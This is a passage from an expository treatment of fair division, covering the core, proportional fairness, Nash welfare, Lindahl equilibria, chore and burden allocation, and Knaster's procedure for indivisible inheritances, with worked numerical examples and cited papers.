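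- **Let S be all n agents.** Then |S|/n is 1, and blocking means finding an outcome that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Since the whole population cannot block o, there is no such outcome, and o is Pareto-optimal.

With two agents, the only groups are each agent alone and both together, so an outcome is in the core exactly when it is proportional and Pareto-optimal. For Ada and Ben's cake, the core is the range of divisions in the earlier table, from Ada's worst to her best. The core does not determine which of these divisions they should choose. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Perles–Maschler solutions to Ann and Bob's two-cake problem are all in the core.

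### What a third agent changes

With three agents, each pair also has a claim to two thirds of the probability. Suppose Amy and Bill want a park and Cleo wants a library, and each gets utility 1 from the preferred project and 0 from the other. A fair coin flip between the projects gives everyone an expected utility of 1/2, which is more than 1/3. It is also Pareto-optimal, because raising the probability of one project lowers the probability of the other. But Amy and Bill can block it, because putting their two thirds of the probability on the park would give each of them at least 2/3.

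Any lottery that gives the park a chance between 1/3 and 2/3 is proportional and Pareto-optimal. Amy and Bill can block any lottery that gives the park less than 2/3, and Cleo can block any that gives the library less than 1/3. The core therefore contains only the lottery that gives the park 2/3 and the library 1/3.

Amy and Bill have the same tastes in this example, but a pair can also block if its members want different things. Suppose the three share two divisible goods. Amy values only good 1, Bill values only good 2, and Cleo values both equally. Each person's utility from everything is 1, so each good is worth 1/2 to Cleo. If Amy and Bill each get a third of the good they value and Cleo gets the rest, everyone has at least 1/3 and nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so the division is proportional and Pareto optimal.

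If Amy and Bill divide everything between themselves, Amy takes good 1 and Bill takes good 2, which gives each of them 1. Two thirds of that is 2/3, twice what each has now, so they block. Their joint claim to two thirds is worth more than two separate claims to a third because they do not compete with each other.

| Amy's and Bill's part of their good | Utilities of Amy, Bill, Cleo | Proportional and Pareto-optimal | Envy-free | In the core |
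|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | yes | no | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | yes | yes | no |
| 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | yes | yes | yes |

The middle row shows that adding envy-freeness would not be enough. The last row is the only division in the core. Cleo needs at least 1/3, so Amy's fraction of good 1 and Bill's fraction of good 2 can add up to at most 4/3. If they do not get exactly 2/3 each, one of them must have more than 2/3, because otherwise the two of them would block. Suppose it is Bill. Amy then has less than 2/3, and she and Cleo can block, since a pair can claim 2/3 of each good. If Amy takes the same amount of good 1 as before and Cleo takes the rest of the pair's claim, Cleo ends up with more than before, because Bill had more than 2/3 of good 2.

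Amy and Cleo keep everything they claim, whereas in a public decision the group can propose any outcome. Cookson and colleagues show that this difference doesn't matter, because a group that objects by proposing a division that gives outsiders some of the goods could object just as well by giving those goods to its own members.

The gap between the core and the two weaker standards can be very large. Fain, Munagala and Shah give an example that, for 20 residents, involves ten yes-or-no questions. Ten residents each care about one question, a different one for each, and get utility 1 if the answer is yes. The other ten get 1 for every no and 1/10 for every yes. If the town answers yes to everything, everyone has a utility of 1. This is proportional, since members of the second group could each get at most 10, and a twentieth of that is 1/2. It is also Pareto-optimal, because changing any answer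 to no would leave someone with nothing. But it is not in the core, because the second group is half the town, and its members would each need at least half of 10, which is 5.

Fain, Munagala and Shah argue that answering no to everything is fairer, because it respects the wishes of half the town, while the other half cannot agree on anything. That seems hard on the ten people who get nothing. If the town can use lotteries, it can flip a coin for each question. This gives the first group 1/2 each and the second group 5.5 each, and the outcome is in the core.

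### A share of the resources or a share of the utility

The general definition lets a group propose anything that the whole population could have but reduces the group's utility from it, while the budget definition reduces the group's money and counts the full utility of what it buys. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, note that the two are equivalent for lotteries. For example, a 2/3 chance of the park is worth two thirds as much to Amy as getting it for certain. The definitions are also equivalent for budgets if utility is proportional to spending.

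The readings give different results if returns diminish. Suppose the town divides money between the park and the library, and a project that gets a fraction x of the budget gives its supporters a utility of √x. On the utility reading, Amy and Bill can each claim 2/3 of their maximum utility of 1, which they reach when the park gets 4/9 of the money. Cleo can claim 1/3, which she reaches when the library gets 1/9. Any division that gives the park between 4/9 and 8/9 is in the core. On the resource reading, Amy and Bill can claim what 2/3 of the money would buy, and Cleo what 1/3 would buy, so the only division in the core gives the park 2/3 and the library 1/3.

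When returns are diminishing and spending nothing brings no utility, the resource reading is always at least as strict as the utility reading. Two thirds of the money then brings at least two thirds of the utility, so any group that can block on the utility reading can also block on the resource reading. If returns are increasing instead, the utility reading is at least as strict. For the two agents with utility x², an equal split passes on the resource reading but fails on the utility reading.

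*Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (2024) distinguishes the same two ideas for single voters, who may be due either a 1/n chance to choose the outcome or control over 1/n of it. Suppose ten voters share a budget and one of them wants only a bench, which costs a tenth of the budget. She is due a one-in-ten chance of getting the bench under the first idea and the bench itself under the second.

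The choice of reading also affects which rules are acceptable. Suppose Amy and Bill each have utility √x, where x is the park's fraction of the money, and Cleo's utility is the library's fraction. The product of the three utilities is highest when each project gets half the money. Amy and Bill then each have a utility of about 0.71, which is more than two thirds of their maximum, so they cannot block on the utility reading. They can block on the resource reading, because two thirds of the money would give them each about 0.82. Fain, Goel and Munagala use examples of this kind to show that maximising the product can lead to a division outside the core of the budget.

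Their version has the advantage of depending only on which outcomes people prefer, so replacing √x with x, or with any other increasing function of x, does not change which groups can object. The utility reading requires knowing how much people like the outcomes, which they may find hard to report, but it applies even when there is nothing to divide. Fain, Munagala and Shah observe that it is difficult to say what a group's resources are when, for instance, the outcome has to be a set of pairings. A fraction of the utility still makes sense there, so the utility reading is more general, but the resource reading seems preferable when there is money to spend.

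### Can a group leave?

In game theory the core is a test of stability. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues explain that a group that is treated unfairly could leave and use its part of the budget as it prefers. Residents of a town generally can't do that. If Amy and Bill dislike the lottery, the council will not give them two thirds of its budget, and if the town is choosing a mayor, the mayor can't be divided. The core would then seem to protect only against departures that groups couldn't make.

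The reply is that the case for the core does not depend on a threat to leave. In a public decision, a single resident cannot leave with 1/n of the budget either, and the 1/n guarantee does not assume that she can. It rests on the idea that she should have as much say as anyone else. If Amy and Bill are each due a third of the say, they are due two thirds between them, and it would be odd if they lost part of it by wanting the same thing. On this view, a blocking coalition's objection is a complaint that its members have less influence than they are due, not a prediction that they will leave.

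*Fair mixing* compares the core to cumulative voting, one of the real voting systems that let groups pool their influence without leaving. Each voter has several votes and may give all of them to one candidate. If 100 voters with three votes each fill three seats, a group of 26 can guarantee its candidate a seat by giving that candidate all 78 of its votes. The other 74 voters have 222 votes, so they cannot give three candidates more than 74 each.

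This also makes the definition's pessimism easier to understand. A group counts only what it does with its own share and assumes the rest is worth nothing to it. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) makes this assumption explicit, following the game theorists Aumann and Scarf. A group S controls a fraction |S|/n of the probability, and it can object only if it can use that share to leave every member at least as well off as before, and at least one better off, however the others use the rest.

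This is equivalent to the usual definition if everyone's worst outcome is worth 0, and stricter otherwise. Suppose we add 10 to all utilities in the park example, so that Amy and Bill value the park at 11 and the library at 10, and Cleo the reverse. Two thirds of 11 is about 7.3, which is less than 10, so no group can block any lottery under the usual definition. If Amy and Bill instead count on a 2/3 chance of the park and, at worst, a 1/3 chance of the library, they can claim 10 + 2/3, and the core again contains only the lottery with 2/3 for the park. In their paper on the harm ratio, Ebadian and colleagues reach the same condition by subtracting each agent's worst utility from all her utilities, as is done for the general fair share.

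Letting a group "go it alone" fails for harmful decisions. Suppose one of three districts has to take a landfill, which gives that district a disutility of 1 and the others 0. If a district could propose any outcome and count only a third of its disutility, it would propose putting the landfill in another district and suffer no harm. Under every lottery, some district has a positive chance of getting the landfill. That district would block, so the core would be empty.

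Cookson and colleagues propose the "completion core", in which each member of a group assumes that those outside it will use their share of the probability in the way that is worst for her. Two districts can then guarantee themselves no better than a 1/3 chance each of getting the landfill, so they cannot block an equal lottery. The rule is rather permissive, though, since it also allows chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

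None of this proves that like-minded people should get more because there are more of them. Cleo may prefer a fair coin flip, and the core does give her less than equal utilities would, but she still gets everything that her own third of the say can secure. Equal utilities look worse when the groups are less balanced. If 99 residents want one project and one resident wants another, equal utilities require an even split, while the core gives the 99 all but 1%. *Fair mixing* suggests that treating a group of any size as one person makes sense if a club has to offer its members some important training, but not if residents are voting on a budget.

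### Standards for some groups

Several other standards are weaker than the core or cover fewer groups. They are easiest to state for the approval budgets of the previous section, where an agent's utility is the fraction of the budget spent on projects she approves.

| Standard | Groups it covers | What it guarantees a group S |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fair share | Single agents | A utility of at least 1/n |
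| Unanimous fair share | Agents who approve exactly the same projects | A utility of at least \|S\|/n for each member |
| Group fair share | All groups | At least \|S\|/n of the budget for projects that someone in S approves |
| Average fair share | Agents who all approve some common project | An average utility of at least \|S\|/n |

Individual fair share is the same as proportionality. Unanimous fair share guarantees Amy and Bill's park two thirds of the budget, but it no longer applies if Bill also approves a swimming pool that Amy does not care about.

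Group fair share covers them in that case too. By the same marriage theorem that helps with the lone divider, the condition holds exactly when the budget can be split into n equal parts, one for each agent, so that each agent's part goes only to projects she approves. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) describes the condition as fairly mild, and many known rules satisfy it, including the conditional utilitarian rule.

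Group fair share is a mild requirement because it does not guarantee agents the gains from cooperation. Suppose one of two agents approves projects a and b, and the other approves a and c. Spending half the budget on b and half on c satisfies group fair share and gives each agent 1/2, but spending everything on a would give each of them 1. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) makes the general point that letting each voter control her own part of the budget does not capture such synergies. Average fair share does capture them here, because both agents approve a and so their average utility has to be 1.

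The core implies both unanimous and group fair share, but neither the core nor average fair share implies the other. *Fair mixing* gives an example with four agents, who approve {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c}. If a and b each get 35% of the budget and c gets 30%, average fair share holds. For instance, the first two agents average 0.525 and need only 0.5. But the first three agents can block this division, because with their three quarters of the budget they could spend 37.5% on each of a and b, which would be better for all three.

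Conversely, a core outcome can violate average fair share. In one example, two of four residents approve only a park, a third approves the park and a library, and the fourth approves only the library. An even split is in the core because the first two each get 1/2, which is what a pair can claim, and the third has nothing to gain by joining them. But the three who approve the park have an average utility of 2/3, less than the required 3/4. Average fair share requires the park to get at least 5/8 of the budget because it counts the third resident's support for the park, even though her utility is already at its maximum. The Nash rule satisfies all of these standards, including the core.

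## Why core outcomes exist when outcomes can be mixed

An outcome is in the core only if no group can block it, and a town of 20 residents contains more than a million possible groups. If the town has to pick one option outright, the core may be empty. In their paper on the harm ratio, Ebadian and colleagues give an example with three agents and two outcomes, X and Y, whose utilities are (1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 1). Agent 3 blocks X, because a third of the 1 it gets from Y is more than the 0 it gets from X. Agents 1 and 2 block Y, because two thirds of the 1 they each get from X is more than 0.1. Since both outcomes are blocked, the core is empty.

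If the agents can draw lots, the core contains a lottery that picks X with probability 17/27, or about 63%. More generally, every outcome that maximises the Nash welfare (the product of the agents' utilities) is in the core whenever the utility set is compact and upper convex, as it is for lotteries and cakes.

### From a product to the core

Some authors define the Nash welfare as the n-th root of the product of the utilities, which ranks outcomes the same way. If Amy and Bill want a park, Cleo wants a library, and the park has probability x, the product is x × x × (1 − x). It is highest at x = 2/3, which is also the only lottery in the core.

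The general proof has three steps. It leaves out agents who get nothing from any outcome.

1. **The maximum exists and is above zero.** The product changes continuously with the utilities, so it reaches a highest value on a compact set. Some outcome is proportional and therefore gives everyone more than zero, so the highest product is more than zero too. Let o be an outcome that reaches it.
2. **Mixing in a little of another outcome cannot raise the product.** Take any outcome o′ and write rᵢ for the ratio uᵢ(o′)/uᵢ(o). If o′ gets a small weight t and o keeps the rest, agent i's utility is uᵢ(o) × (1 + t(rᵢ − 1)). For very small t, this multiplies the product by about 1 + t × [(r₁ − 1) + … + (rₙ − 1)]. If the sum in brackets were positive, the mixture would have a higher product than o. By upper convexity, some outcome is at least as good for everyone as the mixture, so o would not be the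 maximum. The sum is therefore zero or less, which means that
(1/n) × Σ uᵢ(o′)/uᵢ(o) ≤ 1 for every outcome o′ in O.
3. **No group can block.** Suppose a group S could block o with o′. Each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and one member's would be higher, so the ratios in S would add up to more than n. Nobody else's ratio is negative, so the average over all n agents would be above 1, which step 2 rules out.

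The inequality in step 2 is proportional fairness, which Frank Kelly introduced in 1997 for sharing capacity in communication networks. It means that no change of outcome makes the sum of everyone's percentage gains and losses positive. If the town moves from the 2/3 lottery to the park for certain, Amy and Bill each gain 50% and Cleo loses 100%, so the changes cancel out. With the same move from a fair coin flip, Amy and Bill would each gain 100% and Cleo would lose 100%, so the coin flip is not proportionally fair.

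A proportionally fair outcome also maximises the Nash welfare, for any utility set. The geometric mean of the ratios is never higher than their average, so if the average is at most 1 for every alternative, no alternative has a higher product of utilities. Under the two conditions on the utility set, the proportionally fair outcomes are therefore exactly those that maximise the Nash welfare.

Kelly's condition also shows why cake divisions that maximise the Nash welfare are envy-free. Suppose agent i preferred agent j's piece to her own. If she received both pieces, her utility would more than double, j's would fall to zero, and everyone else's would stay the same. The ratios of new to old utility would add up to more than 2 + 0 + (n − 2) = n, so the original division was not proportionally fair.

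### Core outcomes with a lower product

The core can contain outcomes that are not proportionally fair. Suppose two agents can choose any lottery over an outcome worth (1, 1) and another worth (0.5, 1.6). The agents' best utilities are 1 and 1.6, so the 1/n guarantee is 0.5 and 0.8, and (1, 1) gives both of them more. It is also Pareto-optimal, because any weight on the other outcome lowers agent 1's utility. With two agents, these two properties put (1, 1) in the core.

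But a switch to (0.5, 1.6) would cost agent 1 half of her utility and raise agent 2's by 60%, so the average ratio is 1.05. If the other outcome has probability q, the product is

(1 − 0.5q) × (1 + 0.6q) = 1 + 0.1q − 0.3q²,

which is highest at q = 1/6. The Nash optimum therefore gives the agents 11/12 and 1.1. Agent 1 has a fair complaint here. She gives up a twelfth of her utility so that agent 2 can have 10% more, and the core would have allowed her to keep it. The core contains every lottery over the two outcomes, and Kelly's condition picks one of them by a rule for trading off percentages that goes beyond what any group can claim with its own share.

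Ebadian and colleagues define a standard between the core and proportional fairness. A group S may propose an outcome that hurts only members of some group T and leaves everyone outside S and T at least as well off. The members of S multiply their utilities from the proposed outcome by |S|/|S ∪ T| before comparing them with their current utilities, so the reduction is smaller when they hurt fewer people. If T contains everyone, this is the usual test for blocking. Every proportionally fair outcome survives all such objections, and any outcome that survives them all has a geometric mean of utilities at least half the highest possible.

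### Personal prices and equal incomes

There is also an argument from markets. In 1919 the economist Erik Lindahl proposed that people should pay personal tax rates for public goods, and Foley turned related ideas into the equilibrium that carries Lindahl's name. Each agent gets a budget of 1/n and faces her own price for each outcome, per unit of probability. A lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium if some set of prices meets three conditions:

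- Each agent can afford the lottery.
- No agent can afford anything she likes better, even if she may buy probabilities that do not add up to 1.
- The agents' prices for an outcome add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the outcome has a positive probability.

In *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Kroer and Peters (2025) explain the last condition with an imaginary producer who turns one unit of money into one unit of a public good. If the prices added up to more than 1, she would want to produce without limit, and if they added up to less, she would produce nothing.

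In the park-library example, Amy and Bill each pay 1/2 per unit for the park and nothing for the library, while Cleo pays 1 per unit for the library and nothing for the park. Each has 1/3 to spend, so Amy and Bill each buy 2/3 of the park and Cleo buys 1/3 of the library. All three are therefore content with the same lottery, which picks the park with probability 2/3 and the library with probability 1/3.

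The prices also show why no group can block. Suppose a group S would rather spend its probability of |S|/n in another way. The group's plan must cost more than 1/n for a member who prefers it, or she would have bought it already. It must cost at least 1/n for a member who likes it equally well, or she could buy it and spend the rest of her budget on something she values. So the group would have to pay more than |S|/n in total. But the members' prices add up to at most 1 per unit, and the plan contains only |S|/n units, so the total is at most |S|/n.

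If utilities are linear, as expected utilities are, the price of outcome a for agent i in a Lindahl equilibrium x can be written as

pᵢ(a) = (1/n) × uᵢ(a)/uᵢ(x).

The requirement that the prices add up to at most 1 is then Kelly's condition. Cookson and colleagues describe as folklore the result that, for lotteries, Lindahl equilibrium, proportional fairness and maximum Nash welfare select the same outcomes. If there are several such outcomes, each agent gets the same utility from all of them.

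The counterpart for private goods is competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, as in Weller's proof for cakes. In the earlier example with two goods, where Amy values only good 1, Bill only good 2 and Cleo both equally, each good costs 1/2 and each agent has a budget of 1/3. Amy and Bill each buy 2/3 of the good they value, and Cleo buys the remaining third of both. This is the only division in the core. For Ada and Ben's cake, the equilibrium gives Ada the chocolate and Ben the vanilla.

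People pay the same prices for different bundles of private goods, but different prices for the same public goods. Cookson and colleagues review the link between the two settings. If we treat each way of handing out the goods whole as one public outcome, a fractional division corresponds to a lottery over these outcomes. The Lindahl equilibria of this public decision are then exactly the equal-income equilibria of the original problem.

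### Computing the outcome

The logarithm of the Nash welfare is a sum of concave functions, so any local maximum over a convex utility set is also a global maximum, and standard convex optimisation software can find it. A method that Thomas Cover published in 1984 for choosing investments also works, and is simple enough to run by hand. It starts with any lottery that gives every outcome some weight. Each agent then divides her share of 1/n among the outcomes in proportion to how much each contributes to her expected utility under the current lottery. The shares add up to a new lottery, and the agents repeat the step.

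Suppose four agents divide a budget among projects a, b and c, and approve {a}, {a, c}, {a, b} and {b, c}. Starting from an equal split, project a's share rises from 33% to 50%, then to 58% and 62%, and converges to (1 + √17)/8, or about 64%. This number is irrational, so no algorithm can write it as a fraction, but a computer can approximate it as closely as we like.

For decades, nobody had a bound on how quickly the method converges. Renbo Zhao proved one in 2023, and Kroer and Peters independently found the same bound. With m outcomes, the logarithm of the geometric mean is within log(m)/t of its maximum after t rounds. For 100 outcomes, 1,000 rounds bring the geometric mean to within half a per cent of its maximum. To explain why the method works so well, Kroer and Peters wrote a new convex optimisation problem, in which the variables are the amounts each agent contributes to each project,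 and showed that Cover's steps are the same as those of a standard gradient method applied to it.

The new formulation matters most when projects can use only a limited amount of money. In one of their examples, three residents, here called Dora, Emil and Finn, each control 2 million euros and care only about the total spent on projects they like. Dora and Emil both like a bus line that can use at most 3 million. Each resident also has a pet project that can use any amount. The Nash welfare is highest if the bus line and Finn's project get 3 million each, which gives everyone a utility of 3. But Dora and Emil could use their combined 4 million to fund the bus line in full and give half a million to each of their own projects, which would raise their utilities to 3.5.

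Dora and Emil can therefore block on the resource reading of the core, but not on the utility reading. On the utility reading, 6 million could bring each of them at most 4.5, and two thirds of that is exactly 3, no more than they already get. The Nash welfare theorem still holds, but it guarantees the wrong thing if residents think of the budget as partly theirs. In a Lindahl equilibrium, Dora and Emil can each pay half the cost of the bus line and spend the rest on their own projects, and Finn's project gets 2 million.

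In 2016 Fain, Goel and Munagala asked whether a Lindahl equilibrium could be computed efficiently when projects have such limits. Kroer and Peters showed that adding the limits to their new problem as constraints is enough, although the same constraints do not work for the Nash welfare. This gives an algorithm that gets as close to an equilibrium as desired in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. They tested it on data from real city budgets. The slowest case, from Warsaw, had 14,897 voters and 134 projects and took just under 14 minutes.

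The limits also mean that there can be several equilibria with different utilities. Suppose two residents have 1 million each, a shared project can use 1 million, and each also has a project of her own. In one equilibrium, the first resident pays for the whole shared project and the second spends everything on her own, ending up with twice the first resident's utility. In another, they split the cost of the shared project equally. Both outcomes are in the core, so the core does not determine who should pay for a project that everyone wants. Kroer and Peters suggest using their method to choose among equilibria, and here it selects the equal split.

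All of this assumes that someone knows the agents' utilities. If agents only rank the outcomes, Ebadian and colleagues showed that a rule can still guarantee a core outcome up to a factor on the order of log m, and that no rule can do better. A group may still object to such an outcome, but it cannot make all its members better off by more than that factor. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions that recur many times, such as which observations a shared telescope should make. Each research group receives a stock of artificial credits and bids for access. The groups may be tempted to bid low and let others pay, but if the payment rule rewards honest bids, there is an equilibrium in which every group bids its true values multiplied by a fixed factor, and the result is an approximate core outcome. The approximation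 worsens roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. No group has to know the others' values or coordinate with them.

### Four rules compared

The table compares four rules for lotteries. The second column gives the probability each rule assigns to the park when Amy and Bill want the park and Cleo wants the library.

| Rule | Chance of the park | Always proportional | Always Pareto-optimal | Always in the core |
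|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Maximise the lowest utility | 1/2 | only on a common scale | only with a tie-break | no |
| Random dictatorship | 2/3 | yes | no | no |
| Maximise Nash welfare | 2/3 | yes | yes | yes |

Maximising total utility gives Cleo nothing, since every percentage point moved from the library to the park helps two people and hurts one.

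Maximising the lowest utility leads to a coin flip, which Amy and Bill block. Whether this rule is proportional depends on the units. Suppose two agents want different outcomes, worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. The rule gives both a utility of 10/11, far less than the 5 the second agent is due. If everyone's best achievable utility is 1, the rule gives everyone at least 1/n, because random dictatorship already does. The rule can also be wasteful, because it ignores everyone except the worst-off agent. The egalitarian rule avoids this by breaking ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.

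Random dictatorship agrees with the Nash rule in this example only because nobody has a second choice. When the two friends chose a restaurant, random dictatorship never picked the one they both would have preferred to drawing lots. Ebadian and colleagues note in the distortion paper that random dictatorship guarantees a core outcome only up to a factor of m, the number of outcomes.

The Nash rule is the only one of the four that guarantees all three properties. It needs no common scale, since doubling one agent's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, but its choice does depend on where the zero lies. If we add 10 to every utility in the town, the Nash rule selects the park for certain, because Cleo now loses only an eleventh of her utility without the library, which is less than Amy's and Bill's proportional gains combined. Subtracting each agent's worst utility first, as for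 the general fair share, restores the 2/3 lottery.

### Chores

When people divide chores, the 1/n guarantee means that nobody's cost should exceed 1/n of what it would cost her to do everything. The agents can meet this limit in expectation by picking one of themselves at random, with equal chances, to do all the chores. For the core, a group S that objects has to do all the chores itself, but its members count only |S|/n of their cost.

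The equal-income equilibrium also gives core outcomes when agents divide chores. Every chore has a wage, everyone has to earn the same amount, and each agent picks the chores with the least disutility per euro earned. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin, Fedor Sandomirskiy and Elena Yanovskaya showed in 2017 that such equilibria satisfy Kelly's condition with the inequality reversed: for every other division, the average ratio of new to old disutility is at least 1. Cookson and colleagues use this to prove that the equilibria are in the core. If a group S could block, it would do all the work, and its members' ratios would add up to less than n. Everyone else's ratio would be zero, so the average would be below 1, which contradicts the condition.

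The link to a product is looser for chores, however. Maximising the product of the costs would give the chores to whoever dislikes them most, and minimising it would leave one person with no chores, since a single zero makes the product zero. We can find one equilibrium by maximising the product among Pareto-optimal divisions, but there may be others in which the agents bear different costs. The reversed condition is also not sufficient. If two people both dislike a single chore, having one of them do all of it satisfies the condition, because any other division would raise the other person's cost from zero, an infinite proportional increase.

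### Burdens that fall on many people

Public burdens such as the route of a highway are harder, since one decision can harm several people at once. The usual core makes no sense here because every district would propose a site somewhere else, as in the landfill example. With chores, a group has to do all the work itself, but the residents of one street cannot offer to take all of a highway's noise.

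In July 2026 Cookson and colleagues proposed two replacements. One is the completion core, described earlier, in which a group expects the worst from everyone else. The other, the "bounded-externality core", stays closer to chores. When a group S proposes a lottery, it must state a limit α on how much it burdens outsiders, whose costs may be at most α times what they are now. Each member's cost may then be at most

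(n − (n − |S|) × α)/|S|

times her current cost, and the group can object if at least one member does better than her limit. If the group puts nothing on outsiders, α is 0 and the formula is n/|S|, as with chores. If it leaves outsiders' costs as they are, α is 1 and so is the formula, so the members have to find a real improvement.

A lottery is in this core if it meets the reversed Kelly condition and everyone bears some cost. The limits for outsiders and members average exactly 1, so an objection would push the average cost ratio below 1, which the condition rules out. Such a lottery can still be hard to defend, because it can favor the site that would harm more people. Suppose a waste plant can go to site A, which bothers two households, or site B, which bothers one. The only lottery that meets both conditions puts the plant at A with probability 2/3. If 99 households live near A and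 one near B, the probability rises to 99%. In the first case, the completion core gives A only a 1/3 chance, the result if each household controls a third of the probability and uses it to spare itself.

The bounded-externality core does not protect even individual agents, since it can leave one with less than her general fair share. That share is 1/n of the way from her worst outcome to her best. Suppose option A gives agent 1 a disutility of 1 and agent 2 a disutility of 0, while option B gives them disutilities of 1/2 and 1. The only lottery in this core picks B for certain, so agent 2 gets her worst outcome. A coin flip between A and B would give both agents their general fair share.

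With chores, people can get much more than the 1/n guarantee. Doing 1/n of all the chores puts an agent at least (n − 1)/n of the way from her worst outcome, doing everything, to her best, doing nothing. Public burdens do not always allow this. If each of three options spares a different one of three agents and puts a burden of 1 on each of the other two, every lottery leaves someone with an expected burden of at least 2/3, while an (n − 1)/n guarantee would allow at most 1/3.

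Cookson and colleagues also prove that two attractive requirements conflict with the general fair share:

- **Symmetry.** If each of n options burdens a different agent by one unit and nobody else, the rule picks each option with probability 1/n.
- **Consistency.** Suppose the options change in such a way that every new combination of costs was already possible before, or was possible with lower costs. If the agents can still have the costs that the rule chose before, it chooses them again.

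To see the conflict, consider three agents. By symmetry, each bears an expected cost of 1/3. Now replace the options with A, which costs agent 1 a full unit and the others nothing, and B, which costs everyone 1/3. By consistency, the rule must pick B for certain. But B is now the worst outcome for agents 2 and 3, and A costs them nothing, so their general fair share allows a cost of at most 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. No rule can therefore satisfy both symmetry and consistency and always respect the fair share.

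With goods, there is no such clash, because the Nash rule meets the matching requirements and still gives everyone 1/n of her best achievable utility. Burdens differ because the fair share depends on each agent's worst option, which can change when others disappear. Cookson and colleagues would rather give up consistency than symmetry, which seems right, since a rule that treats interchangeable people differently is hard to justify to any of them.

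One proposed rule sets each agent's utility to the amount by which an outcome beats her worst one, then maximises the Nash welfare. The result is always in the completion core, so every agent gets at least her general fair share. In the plant example, the rule chooses site A with probability 1/3.

The rule does less well with ordinary chores. Suppose three flatmates divide the cooking and the cleaning. For two of them, the cooking costs 9 and the cleaning 1, and for the third the costs are 4 and 6. The rule makes the third flatmate do all the cooking at a cost of 4, which exceeds her limit of 10/3. The other two share the cleaning at a cost of 0.5 each. In the equal-income equilibrium, she does 10/27 of the cooking at a cost of about 1.5, and the others bear about 3.3 each. Everyone is within the limit, but two people are much worse off, and the flatmates might not call this fairer.

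The two approaches agree better if, for every agent, some option burdens only her, as with a landfill that affects only the district it is in. Then there is always a lottery that satisfies the reversed Kelly condition and gives everyone a positive cost. This lottery is in both of the new cores, and each agent's cost is at most 1/n of her highest possible cost. Nobody has yet found a rule that achieves this whenever such options exist and also guarantees the general fair share when they do not.

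## Goods that cannot be divided

Two heirs inherit a house and nothing else. Proportionality entitles each to half of what the house is worth to her. If they cannot sell it, pay each other or draw lots, one gets the house and the other gets nothing. Lowering the guarantee to any positive fraction of that half would not help, because the second heir would still get nothing.

Proportionality can also fail when there are several goods. If two heirs both value three goods at 5, 4 and 3, each is due 6, but one of them must get less if the goods are kept whole. A lottery can give each heir 6 in expectation, but the estate is divided only once, so one heir still ends up with less. The alternatives are to compensate people with money, to accept a shortfall that one more good would make up, or to replace 1/n of the total with a benchmark that allows for indivisibility.

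### Paying the others

Knaster, who helped to solve Steinhaus's cake problem, also devised a procedure for objects that nobody can cut. MacTutor's *Knaster* describes it as a sealed-bid auction in which the heirs pay one another. Suppose Nora, Otto and Pia inherit a house and bid 30, 24 and 18 for it, in units of 10,000 euros. The procedure has three steps:

1. The highest bidder, Nora, takes the house. Her fair share is a third of her bid, or 10, so she puts the other 20 into a pot.
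2. Otto and Pia each take a third of their own bids from the pot, which is 8 for Otto and 6 for Pia.
3. The remaining 6 is divided equally, so each of the three gets 2.

| Heir | Bid | A third of the bid | Outcome | Worth to the heir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 30 | 10 | the house, minus 18 | 12 |
| Otto | 24 | 8 | 10 in cash | 10 |
| Pia | 18 | 6 | 8 in cash | 8 |

The amount left in the pot after step 2 is the highest bid minus the average bid, so it is never negative and, as with cakes, there is a surplus whenever the bids differ. An honest bidder therefore gets at least 1/n of her own valuation whatever the others bid. With several objects, the heirs bid on each one separately. In MacTutor's example, four siblings inherit a house, a boat and a car worth £299,200 in total to one of them. He wins none of the three and leaves with £79,700, which is £4,900 more than a quarter of that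 total.

A bidder can still gain by lying, as in cake cutting. If Otto knows the other bids, he can bid 29 and get about 11.1 instead of the 10 he would get by bidding honestly. But if he bids 33, he wins the house and pays 20 for it. Since he values it at 24, he ends up with 4, half of his fair share.

An heir who takes the house also needs cash. Nora must pay at least 14 to give the others their thirds, and MacTutor notes that a winner may not have the money. Otto could instead take the house and pay the others 16, which would leave him with exactly 8. Selling to a stranger satisfies all three only if the price is at least 30, since Nora would otherwise get less than 10.

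Pia may also ask why Otto should get more cash than she does just because he wanted the house more, when neither of them gets it. Nora could instead pay each of them 9, which makes the division envy-free and still gives everyone more than a third. Alkan, Gale and Demange (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, showed that divisions that are both efficient and envy-free always exist if there is enough money to distribute along with the objects. In favor of Knaster's scheme, Samuelson (1980) proved that it is the only one that meets a number of plausible requirements of equity. The choice between equal cash and Knaster's payments depends on whether an heir's claim should grow with her own valuation, as the 1/n guarantee assumes.

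Proportionality requires a smaller outside subsidy than envy-freeness in the worst case. *One Quarter Each (on Average) Ensures Proportionality* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2023) shows that if no item is worth more than a dollar to anyone, a total of n/4 dollars is always enough for a proportional division. Some cases need that much. If n agents share n/2 goods, each worth a dollar to everyone, then each agent is due 50 cents, and at least half of them get no good and need that amount in money. Envy-freeness can take n − 1 dollars, because when n agents all value a single good at a dollar, everyone who goes without it needs a dollar.

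### One good short

Without money, we can at least require that nobody fall short by more than one good. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, introduced this standard for public decisions, and it applies to private goods as a special case. Let M be the set of all goods and Aᵢ the bundle that agent i receives. A division is proportional up to one good if every agent either has her 1/n share already or satisfies

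vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some good g outside Aᵢ.

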